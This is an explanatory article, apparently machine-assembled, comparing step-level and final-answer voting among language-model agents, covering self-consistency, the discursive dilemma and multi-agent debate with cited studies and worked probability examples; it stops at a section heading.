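# Voting on each step or on the final answer in multi-agent language-model reasoning

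## Two places to take the vote

A large language model can give different answers to the same question because it picks its words partly at random. A common way to get more reliable answers is to ask one model several times, or ask several models, and count votes. On a problem that takes many steps of reasoning, the voters can each work through the whole problem and vote once on the final answer, or they can vote at every step. Both methods can use the same models and about the same amount of computing, but they fail in different ways and sometimes produce opposite results from the same individual judgments.

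An agent here is one voter, which may be a separate model or another sample from the same model (a fresh run on the same prompt). A step is the smallest unit of work on which the group votes, such as one inference in an argument, one move in a puzzle or one action in an app. Most schemes count votes by plurality, so the option with the most votes wins, even with less than half of them. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) defines a majority as support from more than half of the voters. If five agents split two, one, one, one, the option with two votes wins by plurality but doesn't have a majority.

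A deviant agent, called Byzantine in distributed computing, is a voter that is faulty or works against the group. It gets one ballot when agents vote only on the final answer and one ballot per step when they vote on each step, which changes what it can do.

In final-answer voting, each agent solves the problem without seeing the others' work. Each step builds on the agent's own earlier steps, including any mistakes in them. Each agent produces a chain of reasoning and an answer, and a plain vote counts only the answers.

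In step-level voting, all agents start from the same state and each proposes a result for the next step. A program counts the proposals, and the winner becomes the committed state, which every agent receives as the starting point for the next step. Agents that proposed something else drop their own versions, so a mistake made by only one agent doesn't carry over into later steps. But an agent that was right and lost the vote must also continue from the wrong state.

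*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is a clear example of voting on each step. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks one at a time between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Each agent handles a single move. It sees the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and must return the next move and the resulting position. Agents keep voting until one option leads every other by a fixed margin. The winning move then goes on the list of moves, and the winning position goes to the next voters. According to the paper, most earlier voting with language models happened at a much higher level than the single step, for instance over complete computer programs.

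### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$ when it starts from a correct state, so that $1-p$ is its per-step error rate. Suppose also that one step's success does not depend on another's, and that nothing repairs a mistake once the agent has made it. Then the chance that a chain of $s$ steps is right from beginning to end is

$$P(\text{all } s \text{ steps right}) = p^s.$$

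An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ chance of completing 100 steps without an error, even though 99% accuracy on an ordinary test would make the problem look solved.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that small gains in per-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. By the formula, success drops to one half after $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$ steps, where $p$ is the per-step accuracy. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer. Voting on steps is therefore attractive for long tasks, where even a small reduction in the per-step error rate greatly improves the chance of success.

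Sinha and colleagues use $p^s$ as an illustration and then show where it fails. They gave models a dictionary that paired short English words with numbers. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet the best one in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors after 15 turns. The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made, which partly explains the decline. The effect persisted in larger models but disappeared in the "thinking" models they tested, which write out long reasoning before they answer.

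This matters for the choice between the two votes because a final-answer voter works from its whole history, including its errors. Committing to a state after each vote can remove that history, provided that the voters see only the accepted result. Sinha and colleagues found that hiding older turns helped models running without thinking. But taking a majority vote over several samples at each turn brought only a marginal improvement for the model they tried, Gemma3 12B, so voting at every turn doesn't guarantee the gains expected from the arithmetic.

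Real errors are also less evenly distributed than a single $p$ implies. According to *LEAD* (2026), they concentrate on a few hard steps, where a model gives the same wrong result more often than the right one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and describes runs that tend to go either well or badly wrong. The formula therefore seems most useful as a baseline for studying how real errors depart from it.

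### Why votes correct errors

The case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 studied juries that choose between two options. Take three agents that are each right 90% of the time and that err independently. Their majority is wrong only if at least two of them err on the same question, and the chance of that is $3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$. Three voters with a 10% error rate have become a group with an error rate below 3%. For an odd number $n$ of voters, the chance that the majority is right is

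$$P(M) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k},$$

where each term is the chance that exactly $k$ of them are right. As Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, state the theorem, this number is greater than $p$ whenever $p$ lies between one half and one, and it approaches certainty as voters join. Even weak voters will do if there are enough of them: at $p = 0.6$ the majority is right about 65% of the time with 3 voters, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101. Below one half the same machinery runs in reverse, and extra voters make the group worse.

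With more than two options, the required accuracy is lower. *Debate or Vote* (2025) proves that a plurality vote of independent agents almost surely finds the right answer, given enough voters, even if that answer is only slightly more likely than each alternative. Independence is the harder condition to meet. Language models often go wrong on the same cases, as *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) points out, so extra votes correct fewer errors than the formula predicts.

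Together, the two formulas imply that the choice of when to vote makes a large difference, at least on paper. Suppose three independent agents, each 99% accurate per step, work through 100 steps that all have to be right. Either way of voting uses 300 judgments. If the agents vote on every step, the majority is right on a given step with probability 0.9997, and the whole chain is right about 97% of the time. If they vote once at the end, each agent has only a 37% chance of a correct chain, and the chance that at least two of the three have one is about 30%, which is worse than using a single agent.

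The comparison favors step voting because it assumes that no steps are hard and that a chain with an error never reaches the right answer. It also uses only three voters, which is too few for plurality voting to work well. With a hundred agents, about 37 would agree on the right answer, and they would win easily if the other 63 were spread over many different wrong ones. Final-answer voting can therefore work on long chains if the agents' wrong answers differ enough.

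### When the two votes disagree

Besides differing in how often they succeed, the two votes can contradict each other even when every agent reasons flawlessly from what it believes. Suppose a shop owes a refund if the customer bought the item within the past 30 days and has not opened it. Three agents assess a claim.

| | Bought within 30 days? | Unopened? | Refund due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
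| Agent 2 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the group votes on the two conditions, both pass two to one and the customer gets the refund, but if it votes on the conclusion, the refund fails two to one. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this problem, called the discursive dilemma, with the same pattern of votes among three judges who must decide whether a valid contract existed and whether the defendant breached it. Step-level voting resembles a premise-based procedure, in which the group votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from the results. Final-answer voting resembles a conclusion-based procedure, in which each member draws a conclusion privately and the group votes only on the conclusion.

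The table alone does not show which verdict is true, but assumptions about the agents can show which is more likely. Suppose each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, and each agent independently judges each condition correctly with probability $p$. A condition backed two to one is then true with probability $p$, because the one "no" cancels one of the "yes" votes. Both conditions hold with probability $p^2$. If agents are right 90% of the time, this is 81%, and the shop should pay. If they are right 60% of the time, it is 36%, and the shop should refuse, even though a majority backed each condition. The two verdicts are equally likely when $p$ is about 71%.

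The two procedures can diverge further than in the refund case. List and Pettit describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device, which they will do only if the danger is serious, the device effective and the loss bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so all three reject the sacrifice, yet every condition wins its vote two to one. A premise-based procedure would therefore commit the group to a conclusion that no member holds. Porello (2017), in *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes*, traces the oddity to the last inference, which the group draws from the accepted premises but most members, reasoning alone, do not.

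No counting rule removes the problem entirely. List and Pettit prove that no rule can accept every possible combination of consistent individual judgments, treat all voters alike, treat all propositions alike, and always return a complete and consistent set of group judgments. The premise-based procedure gives up treating all propositions alike, because the group votes only on the premises and derives the conclusion from them.

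The result can depend on what counts as a premise. Suppose the shop also accepts late returns from members of its loyalty scheme. One agent thinks the customer is on time but not a member, another thinks the customer is a member but late, and the third thinks neither is true. If "on time" and "member" are separate steps, each is rejected two to one. If "on time or a member" is a single step, it passes two to one. Bovens and Rabinowicz give a case of this kind and call the premise-based procedure unstable for that reason. Anyone who designs a step-level vote for language models faces the same problem, because they have to decide where one step ends and the next begins.

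### What each vote needs

Step-level voting requires all agents to be working on the same step and a program that can recognise when two proposals are the same. This is easy in the Towers of Hanoi, where Meyerson and colleagues take the definition of a step as given and require exact matches between votes. In a free-form mathematical proof, one agent may simplify an equation first while another starts with a substitution, and comparing their third lines then makes little sense. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two differently worded results mean the same thing, which would widen the range of tasks but add another source of errors.

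Final-answer voting requires much less, only that the agents' answers be comparable, as numbers or multiple-choice letters are. The agents can reach those answers by entirely different routes. Even so, a long list of possible answers can split the votes among many options. In *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025), 20 voters diagnosed 1,500 clinical cases with more than 100 possible diseases, and majority voting beat the best single model by only 1.8 percentage points.

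Final-answer voting ignores the reasoning steps, so it can also be right for the wrong reasons. If the item in the refund case is actually unopened and 40 days old, Agent 3 has both facts right and refuses the refund. Agent 2 has both facts wrong and also refuses. Voting on the answer correctly denies the refund, though only one of the three agents has both facts right. Voting on the steps wrongly grants it because two agents have the date wrong.

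Voters are right by accident often enough to affect which procedure is better. Bovens and Rabinowicz compare the two procedures for a decision that depends on two conditions, and the results differ because of these accidentally correct votes.

With three voters who judge each condition correctly 60% of the time, and conditions that each hold half the time, their formulas give the conclusion-based vote 73% accuracy and the premise-based vote 71%. Counting only the verdicts that rest on correct majorities throughout puts the premise-based vote ahead, 42% to 30%. When voters are right 90% of the time, the premise-based vote leads on both measures, though only narrowly on accuracy, 97.2% to 96.5%.

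## Self-consistency: one vote over independent solutions

Self-consistency is the plainest form of final-answer voting, and researchers routinely use it as the baseline for more elaborate schemes. A program sends the same problem to one model $N$ times. It sets the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, above zero so that the solutions differ. It then reads the final answer off each solution and returns the one that occurs most often. If $y_i$ is the answer from sample $i$, the result is

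$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_i = a],$$

where the sum counts the samples that ended in answer $a$. Suppose ten samples of a word problem end in 18 four times, in 26 twice, and in 14, 16, 20 and 36 once each. The method returns 18, although six of the ten solutions disagree with it.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They guessed that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, reach the same answer more often than mistaken ones do. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% when it wrote one solution and always chose the most likely next word. Voting over 40 sampled solutions raised the score to 74.4%. The much weaker UL2-20B improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%, since voting can't do much for a model that rarely finds the right answer.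 These models are now out of date, but the procedure hasn't changed.

### The right answer only has to come first

At a given temperature, a model has some fixed probability of giving each possible answer to a question. More samples estimate those probabilities better, so the vote settles on whichever answer the model is most likely to give, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*. Whether that answer is correct is a separate matter. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, write the condition as a difference,

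$$d(x) = \max_{a \neq y} \Pr[a] - \Pr[y],$$

where $y$ is the right answer to question $x$. With enough votes, the right answer almost certainly wins if $d$ is negative and loses if $d$ is positive, as it does on a hard step.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time. In one case the other 70% scatters over fourteen wrong answers at 5% each. In the other, a single wrong answer takes 40% and six more take 5% each. With ties broken at random, the chance that the vote is right comes to roughly this:

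| Samples | Errors scatter | Errors gather |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 48% | 34% |
| 40 | 99% | 22% |
| 400 | nearly 100% | under 1% |

The model is equally accurate in both columns. (The small rise at five samples in the second comes from the minor wrong answers dropping out before the main one pulls ahead.)

In practice, how much errors scatter depends heavily on the kind of question. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight samples per problem from eight open models and computed how often two wrong answers to the same problem agreed. Answers on AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999 (*A Theory of LLM Information Susceptibility*, 2026), which allows many different wrong answers. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. For Qwen3-32B in its reasoning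 mode, two wrong answers agreed 19% of the time on AIME and 74% of the time on GPQA Diamond. Some of this agreement on GPQA Diamond is unavoidable, because with only three wrong options, two wrong answers must agree at least a third of the time on average.

With the same model weights, turning reasoning mode off lowered the two figures to 10% and 61%. Errors clustered more with reasoning on in all ten of Althoubi's comparisons, so the vote was less likely to be right on the problems it could still affect. But reasoning also left far fewer of these problems: the share on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average.

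### What voting adds to newer models

Gains like PaLM's are now unusual because stronger models' answers vary much less from sample to sample. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compares one sample with a vote over five on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The frontier models tested gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of the questions, and when they were wrong, they were usually wrong all five times. For GPT-5, the vote corrected 18 answers and spoiled none, a gain of 1.7 percentage points. Small models were this consistent on only 35% to 45% of the questions and gained 3.9 to 4.9 points, but voting also spoiled some of their correct answers. For one 7-billion-parameter model, it corrected 98 answers and spoiled 58.

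Some of this decline occurs because fewer mistakes are left to fix. In Althoubi's study, going from one sample to eight on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, raised accuracy by 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. Each gain was almost exactly a quarter of the gap between that group's single-sample accuracy and 100%.

Voting over answers from different models seems to help more than voting over repeated samples from one model. In *EMS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the best of nine models averaged 84.8% accuracy over five benchmarks with one answer per question, and 85.8% with a vote over nine samples. A vote with one answer from each of the nine models averaged 87.0%, probably because samples from one model share more mistakes than answers from different models do.

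The plain vote is still the usual choice in competition mathematics, according to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026). Adding further reasoning or checking doesn't easily improve on it. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) separates the cases in which this extra step corrects a wrong vote from those in which it replaces a right one. A method that corrects many errors gains little if it introduces nearly as many.

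### When more samples hurt

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, lists steady improvement with the number of sampled solutions, $N$, as a property of self-consistency. This holds when the right answer is the most likely one on every question. Real tests also include questions on which a wrong answer is most likely, so accuracy can rise and then fall as $N$ grows.

Suppose a test has two possible answers per question. The model is right 85% of the time on 60% of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. A single sample scores 67.0% overall. A majority vote over three samples scores 70.4% and over five scores 71.1%, but over eleven it scores 69.7% and over 101 about 61%. Voting gets nearly all the easy questions right within a few samples, so more samples add little there. On the hard questions, accuracy keeps falling towards zero as samples are added, which pulls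 the overall score towards 60%.

For this two-answer case, Chen and colleagues derive the best number of samples,

$$K^* = 2\,\frac{\log\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of easy questions and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the model's accuracies on easy and hard ones. The example gives 5.2, which matches the peak at five. (One version of the paper prints the condition on $\alpha$ for a rise followed by a fall with its inequality reversed. The example is a counterexample to the condition in that form.) In their experiments GPT-3.5 showed the same rise and fall on high-school physics questions. That model is obsolete, but the arithmetic applies to any model with a mixture of this kind. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) also reports that gains on more modern models level off early and sometimes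 turn into losses at high sample counts.

Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering the chance of a right answer on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from two small models on each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, it raised the average from 27.3% to 31.3% but lowered that chance on 65.7% of the questions. The averages rose because the losses were smaller than the gains. A question that the model answers correctly 20% of the time can lose at most 20 points, while one it answers correctly 45% of the time can gain up to 55 if the right answer is the most common one.

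Bahuguna used eight trial samples to decide which questions needed a full vote, accepting the leading answer if at least 75% of the samples agreed and drawing 64 samples otherwise. This took 63% to 71% as many samples as a full vote on every question, with practically the same accuracy. Even when Qwen's samples agreed most strongly, their shared answer was right only about half the time.

### The DIANOIA comparison

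*DIANOIA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more damaging result for voting. On the 2025 AIME problems, self-consistency scored 56.7%, while the same model answering once scored 70.0%. Self-consistency was one of the baselines for the paper's own system, in which three agents propose solutions in different styles, other agents review them, and a last agent merges them into one answer.

The test has 30 problems, so these scores represent 17 and 21 correct answers. The paper's 95% confidence intervals, 40.0% to 73.3% and 53.3% to 86.7%, overlap widely. Yang and colleagues are careful about this uncertainty when they report their own system's 93.3% on the same problems, but they treat the lower score for voting as confirming a prediction. They argue that voting must amplify errors whenever a model is right less than half the time on a problem.

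That argument is valid if there are only two possible answers, or if the winner needs more than half of the votes. But AIME has a thousand possible answers, and a plurality is enough. In the scattered case above, five votes raised a model's accuracy from 30% to 48%. Althoubi's measurements suggest that AIME is close to that case, since two wrong answers from Qwen3-32B without reasoning agreed only 10% of the time. The DIANOIA experiments used a different Qwen3 model, also with reasoning off. The four lost problems seem more likely to be due to chance than to any general harm from voting, though a few problems with a popular wrong answer could have contributed.

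The baseline was also small, with five samples at temperature 0.7. DIANOIA's standard setup uses three proposals, three reviews and up to three rounds of merging, plus calls to a model that checks the solutions. Five samples is a reasonable cheap baseline, but it can't show how well voting would do on AIME at the same cost as DIANOIA.

The case against voting is stronger for code. Self-consistency improved on the single model by 2.0 points on MBPP, a set of 500 short Python tasks, and by 0.5 points on a function-calling test. Here Yang and colleagues did try larger votes, up to 33 samples on MBPP, and accuracy levelled off at about 77%. They attribute this to fragmentation, in which the correct votes split among the many different programs that can solve the same task. If eight of ten samples are correct but all written differently, and the other two are wrong but identical, the wrong program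 wins with two votes.

However, how much the vote fragments depends on which answers are counted as the same. A program could run all the candidates on a few inputs and group those that return the same outputs, and the votes for the eight correct programs in the example would then be counted together. The comparison on code is also uneven because DIANOIA runs its candidates against the tests that fully determine whether they count as correct and repairs the failures, while a plain vote uses no test results. Using those tests to pick the best of three samples reached only 78.4%, against 84.6% for DIANOIA, so most of DIANOIA's lead on MBPP must come from the repairs and the rest of its design.

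### Weights, rankings and early stopping

Giving more weight to solutions in which the model is more confident has mostly failed to improve on a plain vote. Wang and colleagues weighted each PaLM solution by the probability the model had assigned to its text, adjusted for length, and got 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for the plain vote. The model had assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat the plain vote by a statistically significant margin. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time. A later section covers a different kind of weight, scores from a separate model that checks the steps.

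Confidence may be more useful for reducing computation. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) combines a vote weighted by certainty with a rule that stops sampling once 32 solutions qualify. Averaged over 15 pairings of model and dataset, this method scored 79.5%, compared with 79.7% for drawing 256 solutions every time, and used 18% as many tokens. Results varied across pairings. On AIME 2025, the method raised Qwen3-32B's score from 80.1% to 81.4% but lowered Gemma4-26B's from 96.7% to 94.9%.

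Voters can also rank several answers instead of naming one. Suppose three ballots rank the options a, b, c; two rank them b, c, a; and three rank them c, a, b. A plain count of first choices ties a and c at three votes each. Instant-runoff voting removes b, which has the fewest first choices, and passes its two ballots to c, which wins five to three. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2025) tested instant-runoff voting and two systems that score answers by rank. With eight responses per question, the best of the three beat the plain vote by an average of 3.3 points for LLaMA-3.2-3B and 5.0 points for Qwen-2.5-3B over six tasks. Some of the gain may come from the prompt rather than the counting, because the prompt includes worked examples of weighing the alternatives before ranking them.

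The best sampling temperature depends on the number of samples. Li and colleagues found that a higher temperature makes single solutions worse but lets a large enough vote reach a higher accuracy, often peaking near a temperature of 1.0. Lower temperatures work better with few samples. They therefore lower the temperature during sampling when the top two answers are close and raise it when one is well ahead. With 40 samples from Qwen2.5-1.5B on the MATH benchmark, this raised the average accuracy across ten starting temperatures from 36.5% to 38.7%. The best accuracy from any starting temperature rose only from 40.8% to 41.0%, so the method mainly helps when the starting temperature is badly chosen.

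The safest saving is to stop once the remaining votes can't change the winner. If $t$ of $N$ agents have voted and the top two answers have $m_1$ and $m_2$ votes, the leader is certain to win when

$$m_1 > m_2 + (N - t).$$

With nine agents, voting can stop when one answer leads five to one, because the three remaining votes could bring the runner-up only to four. Liu and colleagues used this rule with nine models and called the most reliable ones first. The average number of agents called fell from 9 to 5.84 and token use fell by 44%, while average accuracy stayed at 87.0%. They rate an agent's reliability by how often it agreed with the group's final answer on similar past questions, without checking whether that answer was right. An agent that makes the same mistakes as the group therefore ranks high, but under this rule a bad ranking can only delay the stop, not change the winning answer.

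## Debate followed by a vote

In self-consistency, agents never see one another's solutions, which might expose their mistakes. Multi-agent debate lets agents read one another's answers and revise their own before the vote. Every agent first solves the problem alone, as in self-consistency. In each later round, a program sends every agent the question, its own last response and the last responses of its peers, and asks for a revised answer. The prompt in *Debate or Vote* tells agents to use the other opinions "carefully as additional advice". After a fixed number of rounds, the program counts the latest answers and returns the most common one.

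In a decentralized debate, every agent reads every other agent's responses. In a sparse debate, each agent reads responses from only some of the others, such as its two neighbours in a ring, which saves tokens. In a centralized debate, one agent reads all the responses and writes the updated response for each round.

Agents exchange whole chains of reasoning, so a correct step found by one agent can reach the others. But the group never votes on that step or commits to it. One agent may adopt it while another ignores it, and each then writes a complete solution. The program counts only final answers, so debate is still voting on the final answer, although the agents' answers are no longer independent.

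### Counting before and after the discussion

Counting the agents' first answers in any debate gives a plain vote. *Debate or Vote* compares this vote with one taken after the discussion, using five copies of one model on seven benchmarks. The benchmarks are random arithmetic expressions, GSM8K word problems, exam questions in professional medicine and in formal logic, HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a text), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and HH-RLHF (choosing the reply that people judged more helpful or less harmful).

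Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% when it answered once and 76.9% with a vote over five first answers. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 62.0% and 72.4%. The averages after debate, in percent, were lower than the plain vote in every setting:

| Form of debate | Qwen, 2 rounds | Qwen, 3 rounds | Qwen, 5 rounds | Llama, 2 rounds | Llama, 3 rounds | Llama, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | 73.8 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 69.3 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
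| Sparse | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 67.9 | 67.5 |
| Centralized | 65.5 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 60.9 | 60.5 | 56.7 |

Qwen's result depends on the two mathematical benchmarks, arithmetic and GSM8K. On arithmetic, the vote before discussion got 99% right, and accuracy fell to 76% after two rounds of decentralized debate. On the other five benchmarks, the same debate averages 70.3%, slightly above the vote's 69.1%. For Llama, the vote still leads on those five, 66.1% to 64.7%.

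The scores also depend heavily on how a program extracts the answer from an agent's text. With a fixed answer format, the vote beat a two-round debate on GSM8K by 94.0% to 88.7%. With the extraction rules of an earlier debate paper, the debate won by 75.3% to 67.0%. Some of the gains from debate reported in older papers may therefore come from formatting.

With larger models, voting and debate scored nearly the same. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best debate scored 94.0%. Three GPT-4 agents scored 99.7% on arithmetic by voting and 98.7% after one round of debate. On CommonsenseQA, they scored 87.2% by voting and 87.9% with debate.

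### Debate as an urn

*Debate or Vote* also offers a theory of why discussion adds so little. In this theory, an agent's belief is like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. To answer, the agent draws a ball and puts it back. It then reads all the agents' answers, including its own, and adds one ball of the matching colour for each.

Suppose five agents each start with three red balls for the right answer and two blue balls for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. Each agent then adds a ball for each of the five answers. On average, three of the added balls are red, which gives each agent six red balls out of ten. An agent's belief in the right answer can rise to 80% or fall to 30% in a particular debate, but the average is still 60%.

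In the formal version, the numbers of balls are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities. Let $A$ be the sum of an agent's parameters and $p_{t-1}$ its belief in the right answer. If it reads $n$ answers, of which $c_t$ are right, its new belief is

$$p_t = \frac{A\,p_{t-1} + c_t}{A + n}.$$

If the agents it reads hold the same average belief as it does, the expected value of $c_t$ is $n\,p_{t-1}$, and so

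$$\mathbb{E}[p_t] = \frac{A\,p_{t-1} + n\,p_{t-1}}{A+n} = p_{t-1}.$$

A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale.

The condition on average beliefs holds when identical agents all read one another. It can fail in a sparse debate. In a ring of four agents where only one starts with the right answer, its two neighbours see that answer and the agent opposite does not, so their beliefs diverge. The condition can also fail when the agents start with different beliefs, although the pooled belief of the group is still a martingale under further conditions.

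The theorem describes each agent's average belief but doesn't determine how discussion affects the vote. In the example with five urns, the majority is right 68.3% of the time before the discussion and 66.7% after one round. The agents have all added the same balls, so they tend to be wrong at the same time, and the vote corrects fewer mistakes.

The update rule makes a stronger assumption, that a right answer has the same influence as a wrong one, since each answer adds one ball whatever argument comes with it. The theorem shows that agents who only count answers gain nothing on average from talking. It doesn't show that language models behave this way, or that agents able to recognise a good argument would gain nothing.

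The measurements fit the theory only loosely. On several benchmarks, average accuracy per agent barely changed between rounds, as the theory predicts. But on formal logic, the accuracy of Qwen's agents fell from 49.4% in the first round of debate to 40.5% in the fifth. On arithmetic, they averaged 54.0% in the first round, compared with 81.4% for the same model alone. Both drops look more like harm from debate than random variation.

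*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a simple model in which debate can raise or lower accuracy. In each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability $a$ and a right agent becomes wrong with probability $b$. Average accuracy then moves towards $a/(a+b)$. If a round corrects 30% of wrong answers and makes 10% of right answers wrong, accuracy moves towards 75%, so agents that start at 60% improve and agents that start at 90% get worse. The model keeps both rates fixed however many peers are right, which is unlikely in a real debate.

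### Favouring the right answer

Debate can improve accuracy on average, rather than follow a martingale, if it favours right answers. *Debate or Vote* tests an extreme case in which any agent that reaches the right answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds of decentralized debate to 82.9%, about 12 points above ordinary debate, but it requires knowing the answers in advance.

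Two practical rules use the majority of the previous round instead. One has agents that agreed with the majority keep their answers, and the other has each agent adopt the majority's answer with a probability of 30%. Both raised the average for two decentralized rounds from about 73% to 76%. That is still slightly below the 76.9% from voting without debate, so the rules may work mainly by keeping the discussion from changing the result of the first vote.

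Different roles helped on the medical questions. When the prompts gave Qwen's agents roles such as doctor, psychologist and programmer, two rounds of decentralized debate scored 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for the vote, a difference of five questions out of 272. On GSM8K, with roles such as mathematician and economist, the vote scored 93.7%, compared with 89.0% for the best debate.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that agents' belief in the right answer rises on average if they give more weight to confident answers and confident answers are more often right. More varied starting answers don't change this drift, but they make a right answer more likely at the outset. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) extends the model of debate to include each agent's criticism of what it reads, and finds that belief in the right answer rises on average when training makes that criticism accurate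 enough.

### Do agents weigh the arguments?

Hu and colleagues (2025) proved that debate beats a majority vote under certain conditions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) explains why this theorem is compatible with the martingale result. Hu and colleagues assume that at least one agent starts with a response that fits the truth better than it fits any alternative. The other agents judge how well the content fits, so this response can influence them more than a wrong one does. Which of the two results applies depends on how a language model responds to the messages it reads.

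Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *When Debate Helps*. They took explanations from earlier debates, deleted every stated answer and option letter, and paired correct explanations with wrong ones of the same length. On both test sets, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B leaned more towards the right answer after reading the correct explanation than after reading the wrong one. The agents therefore respond to reasoning as well as to counts. But a model that moved towards whatever answer an explanation supported would show the same gap, so the test doesn't establish that good arguments persuade more than bad ones.

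Zhao and colleagues also split the gain from debate into three parts:

$$\text{gain} = H R + N I - V L.$$

Here $V$ is the share of questions that the first vote gets right, $H$ the share it gets wrong although some agent has the right answer, and $N$ the share on which no agent has it. $R$ is the fraction of $H$ that debate corrects, $I$ the fraction of $N$ that it corrects, and $L$ the fraction of $V$ that it makes wrong. Suppose the vote is right on 75 of 100 questions and some agent is right on 10 of the other 25. If debate corrects four of those 10 and one of the remaining 15, but makes three of the 75 wrong, the net gain is two questions.

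Debate did better than voting in their main comparison, which set four debating agents against a vote over 20 samples, with computing budgets they count as equal. With Qwen3-4B, debate averaged 74.8% accuracy and the vote 71.6%. With OLMo-3-7B, the averages were 60.1% and 58.2%. Most of Qwen's gain comes from 60 questions on morality, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without that set, debate's lead shrinks from 3.2 to 0.8 points. With OLMo, debate scored lower than the vote on both mathematical benchmarks but 10 points higher on accounting, another set of 60 questions.

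### Paying for the discussion

Debate is expensive because agents read one another's responses as well as writing their own. Suppose $K$ agents write $T$ rounds of responses, including the first, and read only the latest round. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, the debate uses as many tokens as

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

independent samples, where $r$ is the response's share of the tokens in one sample. With five agents, three rounds and $r = 0.2$, that is 23 samples, so comparing the debate with a vote over five answers understates what voting could do for the same money.

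In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, debate scored 56.7% on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options. A vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% and used 29% fewer tokens. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points against debate to 3.5 points in its favour, so the experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit from debate.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also collected comparisons from nine published studies, including *Debate or Vote*. In the eight studies with a sampled or budget-matched baseline, groups of communicating agents scored an average of 4.2 points lower than the baseline. The groups beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they did not beat a set of sampled answers. These figures also cover multi-agent systems that don't use debate, and six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the figures don't show how often debate helps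 in general.

Discussion should be most useful when agents hold different evidence. In another test, each of five agents saw only some of the clues needed to choose among four candidates. Debate was right 18.2% of the time and a vote 7.7%, both below the 25% expected from random guessing. One agent with all the clues scored 92.5%. The agents rarely shared all the clues that only they had.

### Different models in one group

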